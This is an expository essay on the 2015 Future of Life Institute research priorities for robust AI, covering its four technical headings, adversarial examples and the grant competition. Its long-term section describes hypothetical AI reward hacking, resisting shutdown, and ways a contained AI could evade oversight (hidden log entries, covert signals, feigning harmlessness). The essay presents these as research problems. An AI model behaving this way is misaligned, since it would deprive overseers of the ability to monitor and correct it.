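# Robustness in the 2015 Future of Life Institute research priorities and grant program

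## AI safety and machine learning in January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, circulated a short agenda for research on artificial intelligence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, asked what work would make AI systems dependably do what people want, and they gave that whole aim one name: robustness. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and FLI's president. They sorted the near-term technical work into verification, validity, security and control. With money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, FLI then ran a grant competition and funded 37 projects. (The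 2016 date belongs to an online copy. The text was in circulation a year earlier, and *AI Magazine* printed it in December 2015.)

Machine-learning researchers now use "robustness" in a much narrower sense than it has in the 2015 document, and readers who assume the later meaning will misread it. The document's intended audience, the source of its categories, and the state of machine learning at the time help explain what its drafters meant.

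### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

Five people founded FLI in 2014: Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the statistics doctoral student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who worked in developmental psychology. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of the last three. None of the founders ran a machine-learning laboratory, but they could bring together people who did and people who worried about what those laboratories were doing.

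In January 2015, most mainstream computer scientists had little to do with the few small institutes that studied the risks of very capable AI. These institutes included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, whose director, Nick Bostrom, had just published the book *Superintelligence*. In 2008–09, AAAI, the field's main American scholarly society, had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Russell and colleagues recall that the panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines. The panel still wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex computational systems behave.

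The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organising committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Russell. Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) supported the meeting alongside FLI. FLI admitted no journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. According to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, FLI did not make the event public until it was over.

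Very little on the conference programme resembles the technical agenda that came out of the meeting. The four long sessions covered the economic impact of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and law and ethics. None was about the reliability of learned models or the verification of software. The announcement of the law and ethics session included the question of how to ensure that autonomous systems do what we want, listed between lawsuits over self-driving cars and criminal AI. Musk spoke in the intelligence-explosion session, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and Bart Selman of Cornell, a former co-chair of the sceptical AAAI panel.

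The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 January. The letter shares its title with the priorities document, which FLI attached as a list of examples. It has four paragraphs and commits its signatories to rather little. It calls for research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and explains the phrase with "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 150 people signed at the outset, and over 8,000 eventually did. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most closely associated with the revival of neural networks, as well as Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and several MIRI staff.

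Tegmark wanted common ground between people who thought superintelligent machines might end humanity and people like Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who felt that one-sided press coverage maligned the field. Robustness was probably defined so widely partly for this reason, since a researcher who found the intelligence explosion absurd could still sign a letter in favour of self-driving cars that behave as intended.

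Three days later, on 15 January, Musk pledged $10 million for a worldwide research programme that FLI would run. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Robohub carried as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). FLI issued its request for proposals soon afterwards, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*.

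### Boehm's two questions

Russell and his co-authors pair verification with the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity with "Did I build the right system?" Both questions come from software engineering, in particular from Barry Boehm, who worked at the American aerospace and electronics firm TRW. He phrased them as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

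Both GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* and a briefing by Quality Improvement Consultants credit the pair to Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, an article in the first issue of *IEEE Software*. The wording may well be older, since Boehm had already presented a conference paper with nearly the same title, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (Boehm, 1979).

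The idea behind the questions already existed by then. A specification is a statement, formal or not, of what a system has to do. Boehm (1979) argued in *Software Engineering* that a programmer's job is more than turning an arbitrary specification into a correct program, because the program must also be useful to somebody. In one of his examples, a team applied structured programming very well to an order-processing system without first properly working out what the whole system should do, and the result was more error-prone and frustrating than the manual procedure it replaced. In another, a team built a well-organised real-time system that could not run in real time on its users' actual workload.

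Boehm's questions are more precise than some of the textbook definitions that accompany them. Lecture slides from UC Irvine define verification as checking that each phase of development fulfils the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation as checking that the finished software complies with its requirements. Under those definitions, a product that meets foolish requirements passes both checks. Boehm's second question also covers whether the requirements themselves were foolish, and the 2015 research priorities document uses it in this sense.

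"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also changed the tense of Boehm's questions. Boehm was writing about requirements and designs, and his "am I building" refers to a stage when mistakes are still cheap to correct. "Did I build" refers to a finished system, which fits the paper's question about control, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Boehm's pair has no equivalent to that question.

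The borrowed distinction is hard to apply to many learned systems because nobody can write down a full specification for them. Boehm thought formal specification and proof most appropriate where the requirements hardly change and faults are intolerable, as in security kernels and the software that controls the release of nuclear weapons. Engineers building a pedestrian detector, by contrast, cannot state which arrays of pixel values contain a pedestrian, so they collect thousands of labelled photographs and let a program find a rule that agrees with the labels. They then have no full statement of the task against which to answer "Did I build the system right?", and part of verification becomes a matter of whether the photographs were the right ones.

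### Deep learning by the start of 2015

By January 2015, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, dominated image recognition. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples.

The turning point for image recognition came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition, which asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph. Their network missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. Other groups switched to deep networks almost immediately, and by the 2014 competition the winning error rate was under 7%. Google bought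 DeepMind in January 2014.

These figures measure performance on photographs drawn from the same collection as the training set. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example, in training and in testing, is a separate draw from one fixed source. Under this assumption, theory can relate error on the training examples to error on new ones. Russell and colleagues describe this setting as "somewhat unrealistic", and add that even in this setting, prohibitively many examples are needed before the theoretical guarantees mean much.

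**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose a developer uses summer photographs to train a program to read road signs, and it reads 98% of new summer photographs correctly. In winter, half the signs have snow on them, and it reads only 60% of those. Its overall accuracy falls to 79%, although no one has changed or attacked the program. The summer test result was correct, but it applied only to summer conditions. Statisticians knew about the problem well before deep learning took off, and MIT Press published a volume on it, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, in 2009.

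The other kind of failure was newer, at least for deep networks. An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted in December 2013. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, and the altered images looked the same as the originals to a human eye. An image built to fool one network often fooled another with a different design or different training data, so an attacker might not need access to the system under attack.

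A year later, in December 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation for adversarial examples, and a way to generate them with much less computation, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In their best-known example, a strong ImageNet network labels a picture of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern that looks like noise makes the network label the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

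Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. A simple linear classifier multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w and sums the products to get a score, w·x. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For an image of 10,000 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.01, shifting each pixel by 1% of its range raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That can easily be enough to change the classifier's answer, even though no pixel has changed enough for anyone to notice. Random noise of the same size would hardly change the score, because its effects mostly cancel.

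Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. In place of the weights the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel most increases the network's error J:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

One such calculation per image is enough. Training a network on examples of this kind as a defence reduced its error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9% on a standard set of handwritten digits. This was a large improvement, but still far from a guarantee of correct classification.

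All of this was available to the people at the San Juan conference. Sutskever, who co-wrote both the 2012 ImageNet paper and the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, attended and signed the letter. Yet the main text of the priorities document contains neither "deep learning" nor "adversarial example". It mentions neural networks once, in the discussion of verification, citing work from 2006 and 2010. It includes image classification in a list of recent successes, which it attributes to shared theory, data and processing power. Its worked cases are mostly operating-system kernels, vehicles and agents assembled from separate modules.

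"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses vocabulary and examples from before deep learning, although it appeared more than two years into the deep-learning period. The missing terms do not show that the problem was overlooked. The document states repeatedly that its lists are not exhaustive, and its long-term half asks how learned versions of human concepts would generalise, or fail to, "in radically new contexts", which is essentially a question about distribution shift.

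### Two senses of robustness

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark call a system robust when its benefits are assured. This is **broad robustness**, which means that the system reliably does what people want, whatever might cause it to fail. **Narrow robustness**, the later and now more common sense, grew out of the two problems just described. It means that a system's performance holds up under unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

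Any narrow failure that matters to anyone is also a broad one, but some broad failures are not narrow ones. Suppose the owner of a trading program wants profit but has instructed it to maximise the number of trades. The program might follow that instruction flawlessly in markets unlike any in its training data, and every attempt to feed it false prices might fail. It would then be fully robust in the narrow sense, even while losing all of its owner's money.

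The narrow sense of robustness has a great practical advantage because researchers can measure it. They can test a model's accuracy on data from a new source, or its error under the worst change that alters no pixel by more than ε. Measuring broad robustness would require a full statement of what people want from the system, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treated writing one as an unsolved problem.

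## The 2015 research priorities document and its four headings

The four headings take up a fairly small part of the priorities document. Russell and colleagues begin the short-term half with economics (which jobs machines will take over and when, what governments might do about unemployment) and law and ethics (liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy). They then turn to what they call computer science research for robust AI, which they motivate with the examples of autonomous vehicles, trading systems and weapons. They quote Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 warning that society will reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Each heading gets two to four paragraphs there and is covered again in the half on long-term research.

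FLI also published a longer companion text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, to which many people at FLI contributed. It repeats most of the priorities document, adds lists of possible projects, and fills some gaps in the shorter text.

### Verification

Verifying a system means showing that it satisfies stated formal properties. Russell and colleagues describe verification as proof in their list of headings. A page later they describe it as any method that yields "high confidence", which would include testing, but nearly all their examples are proofs.

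The main example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the innermost program on a computer, which shares out memory and processor time and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported checking all of seL4 mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The other example is HACMS, a programme at the American military research agency DARPA to build a set of high-assurance software tools from scratch with formal methods.

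A verified kernel can guarantee that a car's vision program never overwrites the braking program's memory, but not that the vision program recognises a cyclist. Russell and colleagues therefore want proofs about the design of the AI system itself, which they think are most feasible when engineers build an agent from separate modules, each with its own guarantee. For example, one module of a car might estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle and be proven never to overestimate it by more than half a metre. Another might be proven always to halt the car while the estimated distance is still at least two metres. Together, the two proofs guarantee that the car never comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, without anyone having to analyse the two programs as one.

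The modules are those of Russell's own textbook, which separates an agent into predictive models, estimates of the current state, a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), a policy for choosing actions, and learning elements. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that the field lacks the formal "algebra" to define and compare richer designs, such as agents that mix quick reflexes with slow deliberation. A network trained in one piece, from camera pixels to steering angle, would be harder still, since it has no obvious parts that could each be given a separate guarantee.

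Proofs about ordinary software are easier because the programmer can write an exact model of the machine it runs on, whereas a robot's designer knows only part of the robot's environment. One way around this, from 2013 work by Louise Dennis and colleagues, is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the information it has. For example, an engineer might prove that a car never enters a junction that its own records mark as occupied. The proof holds whatever happens on the road because it covers only how the car responds to its records, so it doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid a cyclist its sensors missed.

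Designers who cannot describe the environment in advance often let the system learn about it, and learning makes proof harder again. The relevant theory supplies *probably approximately correct* bounds, or ε-δ bounds, where ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ is the acceptable chance that the training sample was misleading. In the simplest textbook case, a learner picks from a finite set H of possible rules one that agrees with all m training examples. A rule whose true error rate is above ε agrees with m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Summed over all the rules in H, the chance that any such bad rule survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the number of examples that suffices:

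m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition had about 60 million weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, ln|H| is about 1.3 billion, and guaranteeing 99% accuracy would take about 133 billion labelled photographs, whereas its makers had 1.2 million. Sharper bounds exist, and the network worked much better than this calculation suggests, but the gap helps show why Russell and colleagues call the required samples prohibitively large. The bound also covers only the average error rate, so a network that is 99% accurate overall could still misclassify nearly every photograph of some rare and important kind.

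The theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, mostly covers a single agent with a simple architecture that can observe everything relevant about its surroundings. A self-driving car in traffic meets none of these conditions. The same difficulties affect adaptive control and the theory of cyberphysical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Even with a perfect theory of learning, someone would still have to prove that the code correctly implements the learning algorithm.

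The document gives partial programs about as much space as its single mention of neural networks, which cites three works. In a partial program, the programmer fixes the structure of the behaviour and leaves certain choices to be learned. For example, a programmer could require a robot to test its brakes every time before it moves, but let it learn the route. The fixed part is then provable whatever the robot learns, though the guarantee covers only what the programmer thought to fix.

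The long survey is less sure that proof is the right tool. It suggests that good software engineering standards may be a better source of confidence in large AI systems, or that verification may be too expensive for whichever team first gets close to superintelligence. If so, it argues, research should go into the bugs that ordinary testing misses, such as numerical errors that build up only over long runs, bugs that depend on the hardware or on the timing of parallel processes, and "Heisenbugs", which vanish when somebody tries to observe them. Its proposed remedies include programming languages that raise an error by default when a number overflows and better quality control for the most popular machine-learning libraries.

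### Validity

A system can meet its formal requirements and still have unwanted behaviour or consequences. Russell and colleagues explain this using the general form of a verification theorem for an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified agent can violate ψ because φ is false in the real world. It can also satisfy ψ and still behave in ways that people find highly undesirable, which may be because ψ was wrong from the start or was harmless only as long as φ held.

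A warehouse robot can illustrate all the combinations. Let φ mean that the floor is dry and the robot's lane is empty, and let ψ mean that the robot stays in its lane and reaches the shelf within 60 seconds.

| Does φ hold? | Does the robot satisfy ψ? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No, there is oil on the floor | No | The wheels slip and the robot leaves its lane |
| No, a worker has stepped into the lane | Yes | The robot keeps to its lane, arrives on time and hits the worker |
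| Yes | Yes | The robot takes the corners so fast that it breaks the goods |
| Yes | No | Impossible, if the proof is correct and applies to the program that is running |

Verification rules out only the last row.

The document's example comes from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A designer asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its dirt container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. In a room with ten grams of dust, cleaning the floor once scores ten grams, while a hundred rounds of dumping and collecting score a thousand. The assumptions φ all hold, and the robot satisfies the requirement ψ extremely well. Russell and colleagues would rewrite the requirement in terms of how clean the floor is.

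That repair works for the vacuum cleaner because everybody can see what went wrong. In general, they argue, nobody can verify the specification itself, since notions like "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition. To prove that satisfying ψ leads to good outcomes, an engineer would need a formal statement of what a good outcome is, and an engineer who had such a statement would have used it as ψ. Somebody would then have to ask whether *that* statement was right. Validity therefore depends at some stage on people judging behaviour rather than on proof.

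The rest of the short-term discussion of validity is about ethics. Designers have to decide what good behaviour means in each domain, and Russell and colleagues follow Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen in treating the amount of computation required as part of that decision. If a car cannot apply an ethical standard in the fraction of a second before a collision, it needs an approximation that takes less computation, which ethicists and computer scientists would have to work out together. The discussion of validity does not mention training data or learned models. The only part of it that applies to an image classifier given unfamiliar photographs is the general remark that φ may be false.

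The long survey also warns that any explicit set of moral rules seems to be incomplete and to invite perverse interpretations once a system leaves the setting the rules were written for. It speculates that an ensemble of moderately conflicting rulebooks might be more robust than any one of them, and proposes using algebraic topology to compare ethical systems. It is unclear how seriously anyone took the topology proposal.

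### Security

Security is the prevention of intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties. Russell and colleagues tie the security of ordinary software closely to verification, because attackers get in through bugs. Their example is SAFE, another DARPA programme, to build a computer whose hardware and software together enforce rules about what a program may do with each piece of data. Such a machine could stop a program from reading memory that does not belong to it and keep a fault in one component from spreading to others.

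Russell and colleagues expect this sort of design to reduce vulnerabilities like the Heartbleed and Bash bugs, which both came to light in 2014. With Heartbleed, a server sent back as many characters as a visitor claimed to have sent, without checking the claim, and so revealed whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords. Memory protection directly addresses this. It is less relevant to the Bash bug, which did not require illegal access to memory. Bash, a widely used command program, would run commands that a stranger had attached to a piece of text. Russell and colleagues concede that such programmes cannot remove every flaw, since verification is only as strong as the assumptions behind the specification. An attacker looks for a way to make those assumptions, which they write as φ, false.

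Defenders can use machine learning to detect intrusions, analyse malware and search code for exploitable errors, and attackers will probably use it too. Russell and colleagues also expect AI systems to become networked and to need a way to decide which other systems to trust. They point to work on reputation, in which a system keeps a statistical record of how each partner has behaved. For example, a network of temperature sensors might give less and less weight to one that keeps disagreeing with its neighbours. This catches broken sensors and careless attackers, but a patient attacker could behave well until its record was good enough for it to be trusted.

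The priorities document does not discuss adversarial examples, under security or anywhere else, although attacks on learned models look like a clear case of intentional manipulation. The long survey does cite the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues in a list of questions about long-term control. It proposes studying how "deep learning discontinuity/instability" would affect agents that use deep networks for reinforcement learning. It also mentions a possible safeguard in which an agent must have at least two distinct perspectives on a situation before classifying it.

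So at least one contributor had read the paper and seen that it mattered. But that person described the effect as an internal weakness that might make an agent behave strangely, and did not mention an attacker. The proposed safeguard might also be weaker than it sounds. Adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another, so two networks with similar training could give the same wrong answer.

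### Control

Control means keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is operating. It gets the shortest treatment of the four headings. Russell and colleagues have vehicles and weapons in mind. A human is *in the loop* if the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, and *on the loop* if it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

Russell and colleagues regard automated vehicles as a test bed for handing control back and forth between people and machines. The difficulty is mostly that drivers need time to respond. At 110 kilometres an hour a car covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs ten seconds to look up and understand the situation takes over some 300 metres further on. If the system requests help only once it is in trouble, the driver will take over too late, so it needs some way to predict trouble. Russell and colleagues place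 this within a broader question of how to divide tasks between people and computers, so that scarce human judgement goes to the decisions where it is most valuable.

The phrase "meaningful human control" also appears earlier in the document, among the legal questions about weapons, one of which is how to define it. The technical part reuses the phrase without defining it. The heading therefore has nothing like φ and ψ, and it is unclear what would count as solving the problem. For example, a person who supervises a weapon that reacts within a second is formally on the loop, but can hardly be said to control it.

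### The long-term half

The second half of the document concerns systems that would learn as broadly as humans do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that few people could confidently call the probability of such systems negligible, given the record of expert predictions, though they do not claim that the systems are near or even likely. Ernest Rutherford, for example, called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and colleagues say that a non-negligible chance of success justifies a modest investment in research, just as a modest chance of a house fire justifies home insurance.

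A sceptic could also cite the record of predictions, which includes forecasts of machines that never arrived. And insurance pays out when the house burns down, whereas research done decades ahead may address the wrong kind of machine. The argument still seems reasonable for a modest investment, which is all the document proposes.

Russell and colleagues then return to the same four headings. Under verification, the new problem is a system that modifies itself or builds its successor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers building a more capable successor that follows the same policy with the same axioms. To approve the plan, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves from T is true. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, let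 alone that everything it proves is true. The agent could approve successors that reason from weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. The long survey calls this problem the "Löbian obstacle", after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Russell and colleagues leave open whether anyone can overcome it, and whether methods other than formal proof would face a similar obstacle.

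The long-term discussion of validity covers most of what people now call alignment. Explicitly writing down human preferences may be impractical for an agent that acts across many domains. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a utility function that captures an entire body of law. Even a literal rendering of the law was far beyond anyone's ability in 2015, and it would work badly anyway, because legislators rely on people to apply the law flexibly and case by case. Reinforcement learning has a different problem, related to Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A very capable agent might manipulate or seize its own reward signal directly, rather than raise its score by moving dirt around as the vacuum cleaner did.

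Russell and colleagues suggest that systems could learn values instead, for example by observing how a person behaves and inferring what they prefer. They also want work on how learned concepts generalise, and better theory of how agents should reason when they have limited computing power or are part of the environment they reason about.

The long survey describes an odder case, called an "ontological crisis". Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. Its goal no longer refers to anything, and the original instruction doesn't determine what it should do next. This is a failure of both φ and ψ, since the programmers wrote their requirement in terms of a false picture of the world.

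If validity and control remain unsolved in the long term, it may be useful to run an AI system inside a "container" that limits its effects. Security then has to cover attacks from "within" the system as well as from outsiders. The long survey devotes several pages to this problem. It asks whether a program could hide entries in its own log files by inserting unusual control characters, and whether it could signal to the outside through radio waves, vibrations or changes in its power consumption. It proposes tripwires that shut the system down when it uses memory or bandwidth in unexpected ways, and experiments in which a human plays the AI and tries to talk a guard into releasing it. It also says that containers must be convenient, because otherwise the people building AI will not use them.

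They doubt that containment is enough, though. Somebody will eventually want to use the system, and a system with the goal of escaping has reason to appear harmless until then. They conclude that being able to read a system's beliefs and goals from the outside may matter even more than containing it.

In the section on control, Russell and colleagues discuss the argument that an agent pursuing almost any task has reason to avoid being switched off or repurposed, since either would stop it from completing the task. A system that does not resist such changes is called **corrigible**. Acquiring resources is another likely subgoal, because information, safety from disruption and freedom of action help with many tasks. One proposed remedy is to give the agent a "domestic" goal, meaning one limited in scope. Another is to have it discount the future heavily. If an agent values a reward half as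 much for every hour it has to wait, a reward 20 hours away is worth about a millionth of its full value, so the agent would rarely have reason to spend a day gathering resources first. But it would also be useless for any project that takes a day, and it would ignore harm that arrives next week.

### Revisions during 2015

The earliest dated version of the document is from 23 January 2015, eleven days after the open letter, and the published version appeared in the winter issue of *AI Magazine*. The headings and their definitions are the same in both, but other parts of the text changed.

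In their long-term discussion of validity, Russell and colleagues refer to "strong guarantees for machine learning methods" as a topic they have already highlighted for short-term validity research, but the short-term validity part of the published article contains no such passage. The 23 January version has the same reference and also lacks the passage. The corresponding sentence in the long survey refers to "reliable generalization of concepts" as something highlighted earlier, but the survey's short-term validity part has nothing on it.

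The nearest match in the January text is under verification, where Russell and colleagues call for methods of "making strong statements about the performance of machine learning algorithms". They suggest extending work on Bayesian quadrature, a technique that estimates an integral and gives a probability distribution for the estimate's error. The published article omits this sentence, so its reference has no matching passage. An earlier draft probably had a passage on learned models under validity, which somebody then moved to verification or cut without correcting the reference, though this is a guess. If it is right, at least one draft discussed the reliability of machine learning under validity ("Did I build the right system?"), and the published short-term section does not discuss it there.

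Other revisions concern law and ethics. In January, Russell and colleagues asked how to fit autonomous weapons into the chain of command so that responsibility and liability would "be distributed". In the published article, they wanted both to "remain associated with specific human actors", which is nearly the opposite. They also added the question of whether such weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists, and they removed a list of specific techniques for machine ethics from the validity section.

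The conclusion changed as well. The January text ended by restating its aim. By the end of the year, Russell and colleagues reported that people had called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", and they "vigorously contest this characterization". They reply briefly that AI's growing capabilities give it more potential to affect society, that AI researchers have a duty to ensure the effect is beneficial, and that they believe this is possible. They do not name the critics, and the reply would hardly satisfy someone who complained that talk of superintelligence frightens the public. The rest of the article is a better answer to the cruder version of the charge, because operating systems that do not crash and cars that hand over control in good time would make AI easier to sell.

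### What the headings divide

Russell and colleagues introduce the headings by claiming that different ways a system can fail correspond to different areas of research. The headings only partly fit this claim. Verification is a method. Validity concerns a kind of failure, in which the requirements or the assumptions were wrong. Security concerns a cause of failure, a hostile person, and control concerns what people can still do once the system is running.

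The four headings overlap. Suppose somebody puts stickers on a stop sign and a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit sign. An engineer could call this a failure of verification, because nobody had proved anything about the sign reader, or of validity, because the design assumed clean signs. It is also a failure of security, because someone did it on purpose, and of control if the driver had no time to brake. This overlap would be a serious problem if the headings were meant to sort failures into separate categories, but it matters less if they are questions to ask about every system. The informal questions attached to three of the headings suggest that Russell and colleagues meant them that way.

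Security is the only one of the four headings without a question in the priorities document. The long survey gives one, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", but it is noticeably narrower than the definition because manipulation doesn't require access. The person with the stickers only changed the camera's input, which anyone who can stand in front of a camera can do.

Distribution shift is the hardest case to classify. A probably-approximately-correct bound has the same form as the verification theorem, where φ is that all examples, in training and in use, are independent draws from one source, and ψ is that the error rate stays below ε with high probability. When the source changes, φ is false, and the failure belongs under validity. But an engineer could have written the requirement as 95% accuracy on a fixed set of test photographs. A model that misreads snow-covered signs can still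 meet that requirement, so the fault is in ψ. The same failure can therefore be classified differently depending on how the specification is worded. In its short-term priorities, the document discusses the limits of independent, identically distributed data only under verification.

φ is also much harder to work with for a learned model than for a warehouse robot. A sensor can check whether the floor is dry. No single photograph reveals whether it came from the same source as the training set, and in practice the assumption is almost never exactly true. The useful question is then how gracefully performance declines as φ becomes less true, and "if φ then ψ" has no way to express that.

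In January 2017 Richard Mallah, who had contributed to the first draft of the priorities document, sorted well over a hundred topics for the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). He kept the four headings, renaming validity "validation", and added a fifth called "foundations". Robustness to distributional shift went under validation, five levels down, as part of identifying and managing uncertainty. Adversarial machine learning went under security, and corrigibility went under control. Domestic goals and the discounting of future rewards, which had been control topics in 2015, moved to validation, so FLI's boundary between validity (asking for the wrong thing) and control (being unable to correct it afterwards) had shifted within two years.

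The 2015 technical headings omit some subjects entirely. The definition of security covers only *unauthorized* parties, so it excludes a fraudster who pays for a system and uses it as its makers intended, although the legal part mentions oppressors and terrorists in connection with weapons. By 2017 the Future of Life Institute listed misuse risk under security. The priorities document also doesn't discuss how people might inspect what a trained model has learned, which the long survey raises only for the most advanced systems it considers. The priorities document says that automation may widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender, but it doesn't mention that a model can learn to treat groups of people unequally, even without an attacker or unfamiliar data.

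## The 2015 grant competition

FLI issued its request for proposals in the second half of January 2015 and set a first deadline of 1 March. Applicants had about six weeks at most to read the priorities document, decide whether it was relevant to their work, and make their case in 300 to 500 words.

### The request for proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) contains the text of the call. FLI copied the four headings and their definitions into it as examples of computer science topics, and referred applicants to the long survey for more. FLI called the list "very incomplete" and said that, as a rule of thumb, any project to make AI more robust or more beneficial was eligible. It ruled out research with the usual aim of making AI more capable.

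The call also covered law and ethics, economics, education and AI policy. FLI expected to spend very roughly 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, and said it would adjust these shares to the applications. Small groups could apply for project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000, lasting up to three years. Grants of up to $1.5 million were available for founding a research centre on AI policy.

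The grant program gave priority to research that would still help if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could study advanced AI directly or work on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step. The second option made the rule easy to satisfy. For example, someone who wanted to verify a car's braking software could nearly always argue that this work would lead to proofs about more capable machines, and a reviewer would find it hard to show otherwise.

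FLI also wanted its money "to complement, not supplement, conventional funding". It hoped to fund work that was too long-term, speculative or unfashionable to find support elsewhere. It said that work suited to its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from DARPA, a corporate laboratory or the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government agency that funds academic research.

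FLI's rule conflicts with the priorities document, which uses two DARPA programmes, HACMS and SAFE, as its examples of promising work on verification and security. An applicant who proposed similar work would have followed the document closely but, under the rule, applied to the wrong funder. The rule probably favoured research on validity and control, which had fewer established sources of money.

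Reviewers were to rate proposals by expected impact per dollar. FLI said it would support risky research if the chance of success multiplied by the importance of success was high. By that rule, a project with a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units ranks above one that is certain to deliver 4 units.

### The selection and the money

A panel assembled by FLI screened the short proposals and invited some applicants to write full ones of up to 15 pages, due on 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and the panel met in late June to make the final choice. FLI has not named the reviewers. Its call for the next round, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), describes them only as experts in AI, law and economics, most of them professors.

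FLI announced the results on 1 July. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), 37 teams won from nearly 300 applicants. FLI planned to give them about $7 million and keep the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge for whichever areas proved most promising.

Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million. The rest came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project set up by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Its staff read first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave some promising proposals unfunded. Around May they told FLI to expect at least another $1 million. After attending the panel's meeting in June, they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel considered among the strongest.

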